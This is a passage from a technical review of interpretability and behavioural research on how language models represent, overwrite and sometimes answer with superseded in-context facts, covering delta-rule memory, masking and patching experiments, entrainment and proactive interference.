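One experiment comes close to showing that old and new values can coexist, though it used two patterns instead of an old and a new fact. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of words produced by random walks on a hidden graph, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before. They used two graphs over the same sixteen words, a four-by-four grid and a ring, and randomly interleaved 100-token stretches from each.

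Kowalyshyn and colleagues then averaged the hidden states for each word and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data varies most. When the text drew equally on both graphs, the words formed the grid along some of these directions and the ring along others. The researchers conclude that the model encodes both structures at once, in orthogonal subspaces (sets of directions at right angles to each other).

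Principal components are always orthogonal, so their orthogonality is not evidence that the two structures are stored separately. The averaging is a more serious problem, because the average could contain both structures even if no single state did. This would happen if the state for a word reflected only the grid during grid stretches and only the ring during ring stretches. Also, neither graph supersedes the other here, since the text keeps returning to both. A closer test of superseded structure would give the model a long walk on the grid, switch permanently to the ring, and examine single positions well after the switch.

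Their interventions used texts that each followed only one graph, either a grid or a ring. Copying the final token's state at layer 26 from a grid text into a ring text moved the model's predictions 86% of the way towards the grid. Adding one fixed direction to the state, the average difference between grid and ring texts, moved them up to 45% of the way. These results show that the final token's state carries information about which graph applies and that this information affects the output, but they don't show that one state can carry information about both graphs.

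Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a permanent switch. They gave Llama-3.2-1B a thousand random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 300 and standard deviation 100, then changed the mean to 700. The model's predictions quickly centred on the new mean, but they also became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to return to the correct spread. The hidden states followed a path from the region associated with the first distribution to the one associated with the second.

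This looks more like replacement than coexistence. The model is less certain while its estimate moves, but nothing in the result suggests a separate component for the old mean of 300. The wider spread could still be a trace of the old source. If the model gave the old distribution 5% of the weight and the new one 95%, the overall mean would be 680, close to the new value, but the standard deviation would be about 133 instead of 100. The mean and spread alone can't distinguish such a mixture from general uncertainty. A small second peak near 300 in the model's predictions would be better evidence that the old source still had some weight.

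### When the memory itself overwrites

In an ordinary transformer, "drawer" keeps its own entry in the cache. Linear-attention layers, which some newer models use to save memory, instead summarise all the text so far in a fixed-size matrix $S$ and update it in place with each token. *Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) explains that this matrix does not keep a separately accessible value for every earlier position. A researcher can still save the hidden state at "drawer" and probe it, but later tokens have access only to what remains in $S$.

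Each token writes a value vector $v$ under a key vector $k$, and a later token reads from the matrix $S$ by multiplying it by a query vector. In the simplest version, a write adds $vk^\top$ to $S$. If the layer writes the value for the drawer and then the value for the jar under the same key vector of length 1, reading with that key returns the sum of the two values, as *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) points out. The sum doesn't show which value was written last, just as when $A$ and $B$ are the same in the test above.

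The delta rule is an alternative that removes what the key currently retrieves before it writes the new value. In the form that *Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) gives, with $b$ for the strength of the write, it is

$$S' = S(I - b\,kk^\top) + b\,vk^\top$$

Take $b = 1$ and a key of length 1, so that $k^\top k = 1$. Reading the updated matrix with the same key gives

$$S'k = Sk - Sk(k^\top k) + v(k^\top k) = Sk - Sk + v = v$$

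The old value has cancelled out, and it does not survive elsewhere in the matrix. If the state before the update is $S = v_{\text{drawer}}k^\top + R$, where $R$ holds unrelated facts under keys orthogonal to $k$, so that $Rk = 0$, then the update gives $S' = v_{\text{jar}}k^\top + R$. This is exactly the matrix the layer would have if it had never stored the drawer, so no probe could recover the drawer from it.

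Real layers don't meet these conditions exactly. For other values of $b$, the read returns $(1-b)Sk + bv$, so a write with $b = 0.9$ leaves a tenth of the old value in place. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) measures how strongly a layer overwrites by the fraction of the old value it removes. In the version that *cuDNN Linear Attention* describes, the model computes $b$ with a sigmoid function, which can approach 1 but mathematically never reaches it.

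"The key is in the drawer" and "Ana moves the key to the jar" also have to produce the same key vector. If they don't, the second write may leave the stored value "drawer" largely intact. *Erase-then-Delta Attention* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a weakness of the delta rule and adds a separate step that can erase content under one key before the layer writes under another.

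Old values can also persist in a less obvious way when keys overlap. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) notes that a delta write also changes the values stored under keys that overlap with its own. Suppose that, between writing the drawer and the jar under $k$, the layer stores another fact under a key $j$ of length 1, with $k^\top j = 0.3$. If all three writes use $b = 1$, a later read with $j$ includes $-0.3 \times (1 - 0.3^2)$, or about $-0.27$, times the drawer's value. This is because the middle write subtracted the drawer's contribution at $j$, and part of that subtraction remains after the last write removes the drawer at $k$. A read with $k$ returns only the jar, but a probe of the whole matrix might still find the drawer. *Delta N-gram* (Wu, 2026) avoids such overlap in a different kind of writable memory by giving each table row its own key, so a write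 to one row leaves the others unchanged.

No published experiment appears to have overwritten a value in a trained delta-rule layer and then probed the matrix for the old one. In the closest test, Li, Zhang and colleagues tried to read back older values using the keys under which the layer had written them. This worked better in a delta-rule layer without their extra erasing step than in one with it, which fits the idea that extra erasing removes more old content. But the test covered older values in general, not specifically those that later text had replaced.

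Other experiments measure whether a model returns the new value. *SchemaMem* (Goo, Yun and Jung, 2026) trained very small models to store, overwrite and look up values. One model was built from Gated DeltaNet layers, which combine the delta rule with gradual forgetting. With eight addresses and eight possible values, it returned the new value after an overwrite 99.7% of the time at the longest delay used in training, and 27.2% of the time at four times that delay. The new value had become hard to retrieve, but these scores don't distinguish old values from other wrong answers. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (Ghriss and Chakraborty, 2026) also tested repeated writes to the same key, and several of the models it introduced beat Gated DeltaNet.

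Even perfect erasure in these layers would not remove the old value from many current models, because they are hybrids that also contain ordinary attention layers. The hybrids that Li, Zhang and colleagues trained have one ordinary attention layer for every three linear ones. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports that trained hybrids score zero on exact retrieval when they lose their attention cache but keep their fixed-size memory. *The Key Handoff* (2026), however, shows that in four hybrids, fixed-size memory layers after the last attention layer could retrieve a fact from their own memory. Those models' Mamba-2 layers let earlier writes decay but have no delta-rule step to erase them by key. In a hybrid that does use the delta rule, a linear layer could erase the old value completely while the attention layers still held it in their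 cache, at the position where the text mentioned it.

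## Does the old value still affect what the model says?

In nearly every model tested, hiding or altering a superseded statement changes the model's predictions. The effect is usually too small to change the answer, and some of it may occur simply because language models assign a higher probability to almost any word they have recently read. The experiments below differ mainly in how well they rule out this explanation.

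### Masking the same mention before and after it is superseded

Dokme and Heck first confirmed that models depend on a customer's mention of a value. They tested about 1,190 cases per model in which the customer had stated a value at least three turns earlier and the assistant had not repeated it. When they blocked every later position from attending to the mention, the models chose the correct value 20 to 24% of the time, down from 47 to 61%. Blocking other spans of the same length changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. They also replaced the hidden states at the mention with those from a dialogue in which the customer had asked for something else. The models then produced the substituted value 58 to 67% of the time, up from 9 to 12%.

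To compare current and superseded values, they wrote 214 pairs of dialogues. In a typical pair, a customer asks for a cheap restaurant, names an area, and then says "On second thought, make it expensive instead." In one version, the customer's last message confirms the change. In the other, it tells the assistant to ignore the change and keep the first price range. The word "cheap" appears in the same position in both versions, and they differ only in whether the customer still wants a cheap restaurant.

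Dokme and Heck measured how strongly a model favours the first value over the second:

$$z = \log P(\text{cheap}) - \log P(\text{expensive})$$

Masking "cheap" lowered $z$ by 14.66 nats when "cheap" was current and by 6.31 nats when it was superseded, averaged over the eight models. Masking random spans of the same length had almost no effect.

The mask hides the only mention of "cheap" in both versions, so some drop is inevitable in each. The effect of the update is the difference between the two drops. The drop was larger for the current value in all eight models, by 2.7 nats (Mistral-24B) to 16.1 nats (Qwen2.5-72B).

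The 6.31 nats are also weak evidence about the model's answers. They correspond to a roughly 550-fold change in the odds, but if a model already favours "expensive" by 10,000 to 1, masking "cheap" makes it more certain without changing its answer.

Dokme and Heck therefore also counted how often masking turned a preference for the valid value into a preference for the wrong one. In all eight models, masking did more net damage when the masked value was current. But a model could produce this result without taking the update into account. Suppose a model ignored the customer's last message and always preferred "cheap". Masking "cheap" would make it wrong in the version where "cheap" is current and right in the version where it isn't, which is the largest difference the count allows. The drop in nats doesn't have this problem, because such a model should show about the same drop in both versions.

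Masking the area, which the customer never changed, also affected $z$ differently in the two versions, by up to 10 nats in one model. Some of the difference for "cheap" may therefore come from a change in how the model processes the whole request.

### The turns after an update

Dokme and Heck also tracked how much models depended, in the turns after a change, on the original mentions of the old and new values. At first, all eight models depended more on the new mention, by 8.4 to 19.2 nats. One turn later, the new mention's largest lead in any model was 3.1 nats. After four turns, four models depended more on the old mention, by 1.1 to 3.0 nats, and the other four showed no clear difference. Masking the old mention still reduced support for the old value by 4.7 to 11.6 nats.

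This doesn't mean that the models return to the old value, because the masks covered only the original mentions. Speakers often repeat a current value later in the conversation, and each repetition makes its first mention less important. They have less reason to repeat a value they have dropped, so its original mention may remain the only one. The sample also shrank from 727 updates to 334 over the four turns, so the later figures come from a different mix of dialogues.

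Ordinary mistakes are better evidence of whether this influence changes what a model does. In simulated conversations, two of the models wrote database queries based on a customer's requests. Qwen2.5-7B used the old value instead of the current one after 29 of 753 updates, and Llama-3.1-8B did so after 121 of 884. Dokme and Heck then hid the mention of the old value and had the models rewrite the incorrect queries. This fixed 17 of Qwen's 29 errors and 47 of Llama's 121, while hiding a random span fixed 3 and 8.

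When the models had answered correctly, hiding the old mention made 2 of 692 answers wrong for Qwen and 9 of 702 for Llama, while hiding the current mention made 624 and 592 wrong. The old mention therefore caused many of the errors but rarely affected correct answers. The errors that remained after it was hidden could have other causes, or the model could have reached the old value by a route the mask did not cover.

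### The effect of merely mentioning a word

A language model can become more likely to output a word just because the word appeared earlier in the text. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, call this contextual entrainment. They put short texts, in some cases a single random word such as "Promotion", before questions like "What color are mangoes on the inside?" The models became more likely to answer with a word from that text, even when it made no sense as an answer. Such words usually start with a probability between 0.001% and 0.1%, and the earlier mention can make them 10 to 100 times more likely. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones.

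Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, found the same effect for whole sentences in 26 models. A model that has read "Tokyo is part of France" is more likely to repeat that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. The effect is weaker in larger models. Both studies traced entrainment to a small share of the attention heads (3 to 10% in Niu and colleagues' models, 2 to 4% in Liu and Chu's), and switching off these heads greatly reduced it.

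Entrainment could account for much of the 6.31-nat drop. A 100-fold increase in probability is about 4.6 nats, and the drop for the superseded value was smaller than that in two of Dokme and Heck's eight models. This comparison is rough because the models and texts differed. But the paired dialogues can't rule out entrainment. "Cheap" appears once in each version, so mentioning it should have about the same effect in both, and that effect should cancel out when one drop is subtracted from the other. The difference is good evidence that an update weakens the influence of the old mention, but it doesn't show whether the remaining influence comes from the customer's old request or just from the word "cheap".

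### A corrected meeting day

Ding's experiment on corrected statements separates these two possibilities. A typical text is "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." It ends with "To confirm, the meeting is on", and Ding compared the probabilities of the two days as the next word. In the control text, the first sentence is "The dinner is on Thursday." Both texts mention Thursday once, at the same place, but only one says that the meeting was on that day. Ding defined the pull of the old value as

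$$R = \left[\log \frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{meeting}} - \left[\log \frac{P(\text{Thursday})}{P(\text{Monday})}\right]_{\text{dinner}}$$

Ding measured this pull on 200 items built from ten templates, which also covered facts such as where an object is and which city a person lives in. In eight of nine models, the pull was between 0.6 and 2.3 nats, so the corrected statement made the odds of the old value roughly two to ten times higher than in the control. The ninth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, moved away from the old value. Entrainment can't easily explain the pull, because "Thursday" appears equally often in both texts. A pull of this size doesn't mean that the model answers "Thursday", since "Monday" may remain far more likely.

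The control does not rule out another simple explanation. Language models tend to continue a repeated phrase the way it continued before. The final "the meeting is on" repeats the phrase that came before "Thursday", while "The dinner is on" matches that phrase less closely. A model could therefore copy "Thursday" without treating it as a possible day for the meeting.

The attention-blocking results mentioned earlier make such copying an unlikely explanation in six of the nine models. Copying "Thursday" this way would require the answer position to read the first sentence directly. In the five of these six models for which Ding gives figures, blocking that access left 110 to 208% of the pull, while blocking access from all later positions left at most 21%.

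The old value must therefore reach the answer through later text. For instance, while processing the correction, the model may attend to the first sentence and copy some information about Thursday into the correction's hidden states, from which it could reach the answer. The result is indirect evidence that later positions can hold information about a superseded value, which the probes at the decision site could not establish.

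In the other three models, the pull depends at least partly on the answer's direct access to the first sentence. Blocking that access left 16% of the pull in Qwen2.5-7B and 48% in Llama-3.1-70B. In Qwen2.5-32B, where the pull was only 0.56 nats before blocking, it reversed the pull. Simple copying remains a possible explanation for these models.

Ding also tested whether the pull depends on the model having first processed the statement as true. Another version of the text had the word "Mistake" before the statement, marking it as wrong in advance. Ding copied the statement's hidden states from that version into the original text. Contrary to Ding's prediction, 72 to 108% of the pull remained in the eight models that showed a pull. So the statement seems to affect later text in much the same way whether or not it was marked as wrong beforehand. This is evidence against the view that the pull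 shows the model still treats Thursday as the correct day for the meeting.

### An abandoned reading without repeated words

Ding's garden-path experiments are the clearest evidence that an abandoned interpretation can keep its influence. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the abandoned reading is that the man hunted the deer. The next text begins with a phrase such as "While the nurse washed the baby". Ding measured whether the model preferred a comma after "baby", which makes the baby the object, or after "washed", which makes it the subject of a new clause. The two texts share no nouns or main verbs, so entrainment of those words can't explain the result. The effect must come from the grammatical role the model first gave "the deer".

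The first sentence might also affect the second because it lacks a comma, or because "hunted" is a verb that can take an object. Ding removed both influences by comparing four versions of the sentence:

$$A = (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}})_{\text{no comma}} - (L_{\text{hunted}} - L_{\text{slept}})_{\text{comma}}$$

$L$ measures, in nats, how strongly the model prefers an object in the next text. "Slept" can't take an object, and a comma after "hunted" prevents the object reading from the start. Only the version with "hunted" and no comma leads the model to form the object reading and then abandon it.

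Ding compared the resulting average of 0.72 nats with the effect in the sentence "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods", where the deer really is the object. The abandoned reading had 76% of the effect of this real object.

Two further controls tested other explanations. The first, "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", also lacks the comma, but "they" can't be an object. Measured against sentences like this, the effect still averaged 0.47 nats and was positive in all 22 models, so most of it doesn't come from copying a habit of leaving out commas. The second, "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods", keeps the words "hunted the deer" but puts "hunted" in a passive clause, which rules out reading "the deer" as its object. These sentences produced a median of only 12% of the original effect, but 45% in Llama-3.1-70B and more than half in two versions of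 Qwen2.5-7B. In those models, much of the effect may come from the string "hunted the deer" itself.

The effect also appeared when models wrote their own continuations. Ding had 12 models complete fragments such as "While the nurse washed". After a garden-path sentence, the models included an object 5 percentage points more often than expected from the controls.

Most of the effect disappeared when Ding replaced the hidden states of "the deer", which the model computes before it reaches "ran". To check whether the replacement itself caused the loss, Ding instead used states that still represented the deer as an object, taken from the same sentence when it followed an unrelated opening. With these states, 70 to 111% of the effect remained.

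A linear probe classified nouns as objects or subjects from these states with 96 to 99% accuracy. Moving the states along the probe's direction removed more of the effect than moving them in random directions, but only in three of seven models. The probe's direction therefore captured only part of what influenced later text.

The end of the garden-path sentence also affects later text. In most models, a more surprising "ran" made the next sentence of this kind less surprising, and patching traced this effect mainly to "ran into the woods". The abandoned reading and the adjustment to the correct one therefore influence later text from different positions in the same sentence.

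### Withdrawing a premise without replacing it

A correction like the one about the meeting supplies a new value, but sometimes a speaker only takes a statement back. A speaker who withdraws "B has priority" isn't claiming that B lacks priority. The listener has to work from the remaining information, which may support the same answer as before.

*Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) tested this on ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement about B's priority and asks again, with the earlier text and the model's answer still in the conversation. B is still correct because it has the highest score.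 In a second version, A scores 9 and B scores 7, so the answer should change to A after the withdrawal.

The other three tasks used existing benchmarks. One was bAbI, the set of stories about people moving between rooms. In the other two, the logic benchmarks FOLIO and ProofWriter, a withdrawal either leaves the conclusion supported or changes the answer to "Unknown". The table shows the ten models' average accuracy when they answered directly and when they wrote a brief reason first.

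| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay, direct | Answer should change, direct | Answer should stay, with reason | Answer should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

On the priority task, the models gave up answer B too readily, even when it was still correct. If the withdrawn premise had kept its full influence, they would have kept choosing B, and those cases would have been easy. Entrainment can't explain the result either, because the withdrawal mentions B again, which should make B more likely.

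One possible explanation is a signal like the remove tag that Tang and colleagues found, which suppresses an object everywhere, not just in the box it left. "Withdraw 'B has priority'" might make the model discount B as a candidate when it should discount only B's priority. In some of its written reasons, the model left the candidate out and compared only the other two, which fits this explanation. Park and colleagues did not look for such a signal in the hidden states.

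The results on the logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models often gave wrong answers before any withdrawal. On FOLIO, the gap between 30.9% and 81.3% suggests that the models tend to answer "Unknown" after any withdrawal, whether or not it should change the answer.

The bAbI task is closest to the story of Ana's key. Mary moves to the kitchen and then to the garden, and the user then withdraws the report about the garden, so the superseded kitchen becomes the best answer again. The models handled changes of this kind correctly 56.4% of the time, or 80.1% with a written reason. Keeping the old value available is useful here, because a model that had lost all access to it could only guess. The accuracy figures don't show how often the wrong answers repeated the withdrawn location.

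Park and colleagues also tested whether models rely on the original evidence or on their own earlier answer. They blocked attention from the last input token to one or the other. On the priority task, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence reduced accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, while blocking the earlier answer raised it by 0.9. This is only weak evidence that the earlier answer has little influence, since information about it could still reach the last token through other positions.

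Telling five of the models to judge from the remaining evidence improved direct accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Fine-tuning the same five on a task raised that accuracy by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the task. But fine-tuning on the priority task alone raised accuracy on the other three by only 2.0 to 6.0 points, so the models may have learned the pattern of each task more than a general way to reconsider a conclusion.

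## When does a model answer with the old value?

Dokme and Heck found that models seldom answer with the old value after a single update, although its mention still affects their predictions. The error becomes common when a text changes the same fact many times, and even more common when the text repeats an old value shortly before the question.

### Changing a fact hundreds of times

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models long lists of assignments such as "visual art: Pollock" and "landform: moraine". Each list assigned between 3 and 400 values in turn to each of 46 variables, with the variables interleaved. The model then had to report the last value of every variable. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values per variable, so going from 10 values to 20 lowered it about as much as going from 100 to 200. The largest models still did fairly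 well at 400 values per variable, while all but one of the mid-sized models fell from perfect accuracy to zero.

Adding values also makes the text longer, so Wang and Sun kept the list the same length and changed only the number of variables in the question. Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time when asked about two variables and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46, so length alone can't explain the failures.

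When a list had few updates, the models' wrong answers were mostly values from just before the final value. With more updates, the wrong answers came from further back. With the most updates, models increasingly gave values that appeared nowhere in the list, although many wrong answers were still among the first few values of the variable asked about.

Wang and Sun took the design from psychology, where proactive interference means that earlier learning makes it harder to recall something newer. Wang describes a typical experiment on the project's website: people see the same cues repeatedly, each time with a new item, and must report the latest item for each cue. Earlier items make this harder for people only up to a point, after which more of them have little further effect, but the models showed no such plateau. Psychologists attribute the human plateau to people detaching an outdated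 item from its cue before they store the next.

The analogy is limited because people in these experiments can no longer see the items, while a model's prompt still contains every value, including the correct one. The model fails to select it, so "forgetting" is a misleading name for the problem.

People can also discard items when told to. Wang and Sun tested whether models can too by inserting an instruction to forget all earlier updates to a variable. At 100 updates, the instruction raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points, and the wrong answers then clustered on the values just before it. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. In it, a question about the current values was followed by an invented answer and a request to start tracking a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45.

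### First values and last values

In *Diagnosing Retrieval Bias Under Multiple In-Context Knowledge Updates in Large Language Models*, Qiao, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for both the first and last values in a list. If long lists simply made values hard to find, the two should be about equally hard to recall. The researchers used lists that gave one variable between 32 and 512 random words as values, and 164 real sequences, such as the presidents of Italy, averaging about nine values.

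| Model | Random words, first value | Random words, last value | Real sequences, first value | Real sequences, last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.3% | 4.5% | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.3% | 18.7% | 99.4% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100% | 72.2% | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 100% | 80.7% | – | – |

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found the same asymmetry in all 39 models they compared. Like Wang and Sun, they used 46 variables. When each variable had three values, average accuracy was about 94% for both first and last values. When each had 300, accuracy was 25% for first values and 3% for last values. People more often show the reverse pattern, in which new learning disrupts the old.

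The gap between accuracy on first and last values varied widely across models. On a score that combines accuracy at all list lengths, with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186 for first values and 22 for last values. Claude Opus 4.5 got 178 and 170, so the transformer design doesn't make this weakness unavoidable.

Causal attention may be one reason why first values are easier to find. The hidden state at the first assignment can already encode that the variable had no earlier value, but no assignment's hidden state can encode that it is the last, because that depends on later text. A model could therefore use this encoded information to find the first value, but it has to compare the candidates with each other to find the last. Neither study tested this explanation.

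### Old values or long prompts?

In *When Context Changes*, Guo and colleagues separated the effect of updates from the effect of length more directly. Their basic test reassigns one variable several times and fills the rest of the prompt with unrelated lines. With two old values, Qwen2.5-7B gave the current one 91% of the time in 20-line prompts and 70% of the time in 80-line prompts. With eight old values, the figures were 51% and 38%. Its accuracy was nearly perfect on prompts of the same length that never reassigned the variable. Longer prompts therefore reduce accuracy mainly when they contain old values that the model can confuse with the current one.

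Of the model's 333 wrong answers, 331 were old values of the right variable, and the other two were values that appeared elsewhere in the prompt. Larger models also made this kind of error. In 320-line prompts with 64 old values, GPT-4o gave an old value in 7 of 50 cases and Qwen2.5-72B in 11 of 50, and neither made any other kind of mistake.

In these errors, the models tended to give recent old values, which seems to conflict with the pull towards early values in the previous experiments. When there were eight old values, 44% of Qwen2.5-7B's old-value errors gave the most recent one, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Differences between models explain part of this. Qiao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers came from near the end of the list, while Llama-3.1-8B's shifted towards the beginning. The number of updates and the number of variables in the question probably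 matter too.

Old values also don't account for most errors in every task with changing facts. When Guo and colleagues ran Kim and Schuster's box benchmark, only 25.9% of the wrong answers exactly matched an earlier state of the box. In BABILong, which hides bAbI stories in long texts, the figure was 1.4%. The overwrite test makes other errors unlikely, because the model only has to copy one of a few values assigned to a named variable.

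Having a model choose from a list can also hide its tendency to answer with the old value. *Do LLMs Forget What They Should?* tested Qwen2.5-7B on changing preferences in ICF-Bench, its benchmark of 2,000 dialogues. The model was right about 70% of the time whether it wrote its own answer or chose from a list, but old preferences made up 82.1% of its errors when it wrote the answer and 29.4% when it chose. The 82.1% figure is less certain because GPT-4o labelled many of the written answers.

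### The current value is still readable

Guo and colleagues tested whether a model that answers with an old value has lost the current one. They used 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes a preference about music, meals or learning style up to six times and mentions other preferences. Qwen2.5-7B answered 471 of them correctly and gave an old value in 589. On those errors, a linear probe at the answer position gave the current value an average probability of 84.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was 82.2%. Adjusted for prompt length, both averages were only about 7 percentage points lower than on correct answers.

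This result is stronger than recovering a value at its own mention, because the probe had to pick the current value out of 21 candidates, up to six of which were old values of the same variable. Dokme and Heck's probes mostly failed at a similar choice, perhaps because they read a position before the text had named the slot, whereas here the question has already named the variable.

The test dialogues used the same templates as the training dialogues, so the probe could have learned regularities in how the generator arranges updates. As with any probe, its success also doesn't show that the model used the information or represented the old value as true.

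The researchers then compared how much attention the answer position gave to each kind of assignment. If $A_{\text{old}}$ and $A_{\text{current}}$ are the total attention weights on the old and current assignments, the old values' share is

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

In Qwen2.5-7B, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly, and the difference was largest in the late layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was 1.2 points higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The paper calls the shift "attention drift". Guo and colleagues found that five models shifted attention towards old values when prompts contained conflicting updates, compared with prompts that didn't. The shift also occurred when the models answered correctly, so it can accompany an error but isn't enough to cause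 one.

### How old values compete for attention

Attention weights add up to one, so the current value can lose attention even if its own score stays the same. Suppose that an attention head gives the current value a score of 1 and each of $k$ old values a score of 0. Ignoring the rest of the text, the current value's share is

$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + k\,e^{0}} = \frac{e}{e + k}$$

The current value receives 73% of the attention with one old value, 25% with eight and 4% with 64. With 64, the old values together receive 96%, but each receives only 1.5%, and the current value still gets 2.7 times as much as any one of them.

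Whether the model then gives a wrong answer depends on how it uses this mixture. Guo and colleagues analyse a simplified one-layer transformer that copies each value with a probability equal to its share of attention. With 64 old values, it would be wrong 96% of the time. The real models, however, generated text at temperature zero, so they always chose the most likely next token. If each position supported only its own value, they would always choose the current value, because no single old value has a higher score. A large combined share of attention on old values therefore doesn't explain an error unless one of them scores higher than the current value.

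Uneven scores could lead a model to answer with an old value. If each old value independently has a 5% chance of scoring higher than the current one, the chance that at least one does is 5% with one old value, 34% with eight and 96% with 64. Old values might also raise each other's chances, for instance if several begin with the same token.

The formula fits the shape of Wang and Sun's results quite well. If the current value's advantage is $\Delta$ instead of 1, its share becomes

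$$\frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta} + k} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\ln k - \Delta}}$$

The share depends on the number of old values, $k$, only through its logarithm, and the middle of the curve is nearly straight when plotted against $\log k$. To keep the share at 0.73 as the number of old values increases from one to 64, the advantage would have to grow from 1 to about 5.2. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve, so the fit is only suggestive.

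The account also doesn't explain why accuracy collapsed when Wang and Sun asked about 46 variables instead of two. Asking about more variables doesn't add old values of any one variable, and in the one-layer model, the values of other variables don't change the odds between current and old. Wang and Sun think the models have a limited capacity for resisting interference, which all the variables share. Alternatively, the models may process the list differently when the instructions at the top name many variables to track.

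### Why being nearest doesn't guarantee the highest score

The latest assignment is closer to the question than the earlier ones, so one might expect it to win on position. Many models, including Qwen and Llama, represent position by rotating the query and key vectors through angles proportional to their positions in the text. For two assignments with the same content, the attention score then depends only on the distance $d$ from the question:

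$$\varphi(d) = \sum_b w_b \cos(d\,\theta_b + \psi_b)$$

Each $b$ is a pair of dimensions that rotates at its own speed $\theta_b$, and $w_b$ and $\psi_b$ depend on the content of the query and key. A sum of cosines rises and falls as the distance grows, so a nearer assignment can score lower than a more distant one.

Guo and colleagues give an example with a single pair of dimensions that completes a rotation every ten positions, with $w = 1$ and $\psi = 0$. If the current assignment is at distance 1 and the old one at distance 5, their scores are 0.81 and −1, and the odds are about 6 to 1 in favour of the current value. Adding five tokens before the question increases the distances to 6 and 10. The scores become −0.81 and 1, and the odds become about 6 to 1 in favour of the old value, though the order of the two assignments hasn't changed.

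A real attention head combines many rotation speeds, and the hidden state at a later assignment can also encode that there were earlier ones. A model can therefore learn to prefer the latest value, as the good results of some models show. The mathematics shows only that rotary position encoding doesn't provide this preference automatically. Guo and colleagues did not measure how much the lack of a built-in preference contributes to errors.

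### Finding the parts that decide the answer

To test for causes, the researchers took 120 prompts that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and made a version of each that it got right. They did this by changing the variable's name in the earlier assignments. All the values stayed in place, but the old ones now belonged to other variables. They then copied parts of the successful run into the failed one and measured the gap $g$ between the scores of the current and old values as answers:

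$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

An $R$ of 100 means the replacement fully restored the gap from the successful run, and a negative $R$ means it moved the model further towards the old value.

| What they copied from the successful run | Average $R$ |
|---|---|
| Hidden states in early and middle layers | −0.5 |
| Hidden states in late layers | 78.1 |
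| Attention keys of the old assignments | 49.2 |
| Attention key of the current assignment | −21.3 |
| Query at the final position | 11.2 |

The model seems to settle on a value late, and its choice depends heavily on how well the question matches the keys of the old assignments. This second finding follows partly from the design, since the copied keys come from a text where those assignments concern other variables. It shows where the old values compete with the current one but doesn't explain why the latest assignment doesn't determine the answer.

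The current assignment updates an existing variable in the original prompt but is the first to use the name in the altered prompt. Its original key may therefore encode that it is an update, which would help the model choose it. Replacing that key would remove this help, which could explain the negative result for the current assignment. Guo and colleagues did not test this explanation.

They could trace the process further in Pythia-160M, a very small model that often answers with the old value. Removing the attention heads that most favoured old values corrected 38.4% of these errors, compared with 8.7% for randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In 39 of 121 failures, the model already favoured the old value right after the update. In the other 82, it first favoured the new value and switched to the old one only after processing later text. Replacing the update's attention key with one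 from a successful run fixed 93% of failures if the question came right after the update, but only 9% if the rest of the conversation came first. The larger models made too few errors in this version of the test for the same analysis.

### Mentioning the old value again

In that experiment, the rest of the conversation mentioned the old value again. The user also returns to an old value near the end of half of the 1,200 preference dialogues, saying something like "I am still thinking about visual when I compare options". Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 84.8% of the dialogues with such a remark and 14.5% of those without one. For GPT-4o, the rates were 19.0% with the remark and 2.3% without it.

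Much of this effect comes from ambiguity, since a user who is "still thinking about" visual learning may well be returning to it. When Guo and colleagues reworded the remark to say that visual "was an earlier choice" and is no longer current, Qwen's old-value rate fell to 25.5% and GPT-4o's fell to zero. With neutral text in place of the remark, Qwen's rate was 17.0%, so an explicitly outdated mention still added 8.5 percentage points. The 84.8% figure therefore overstates how often the model mistakes an old preference for a current one.

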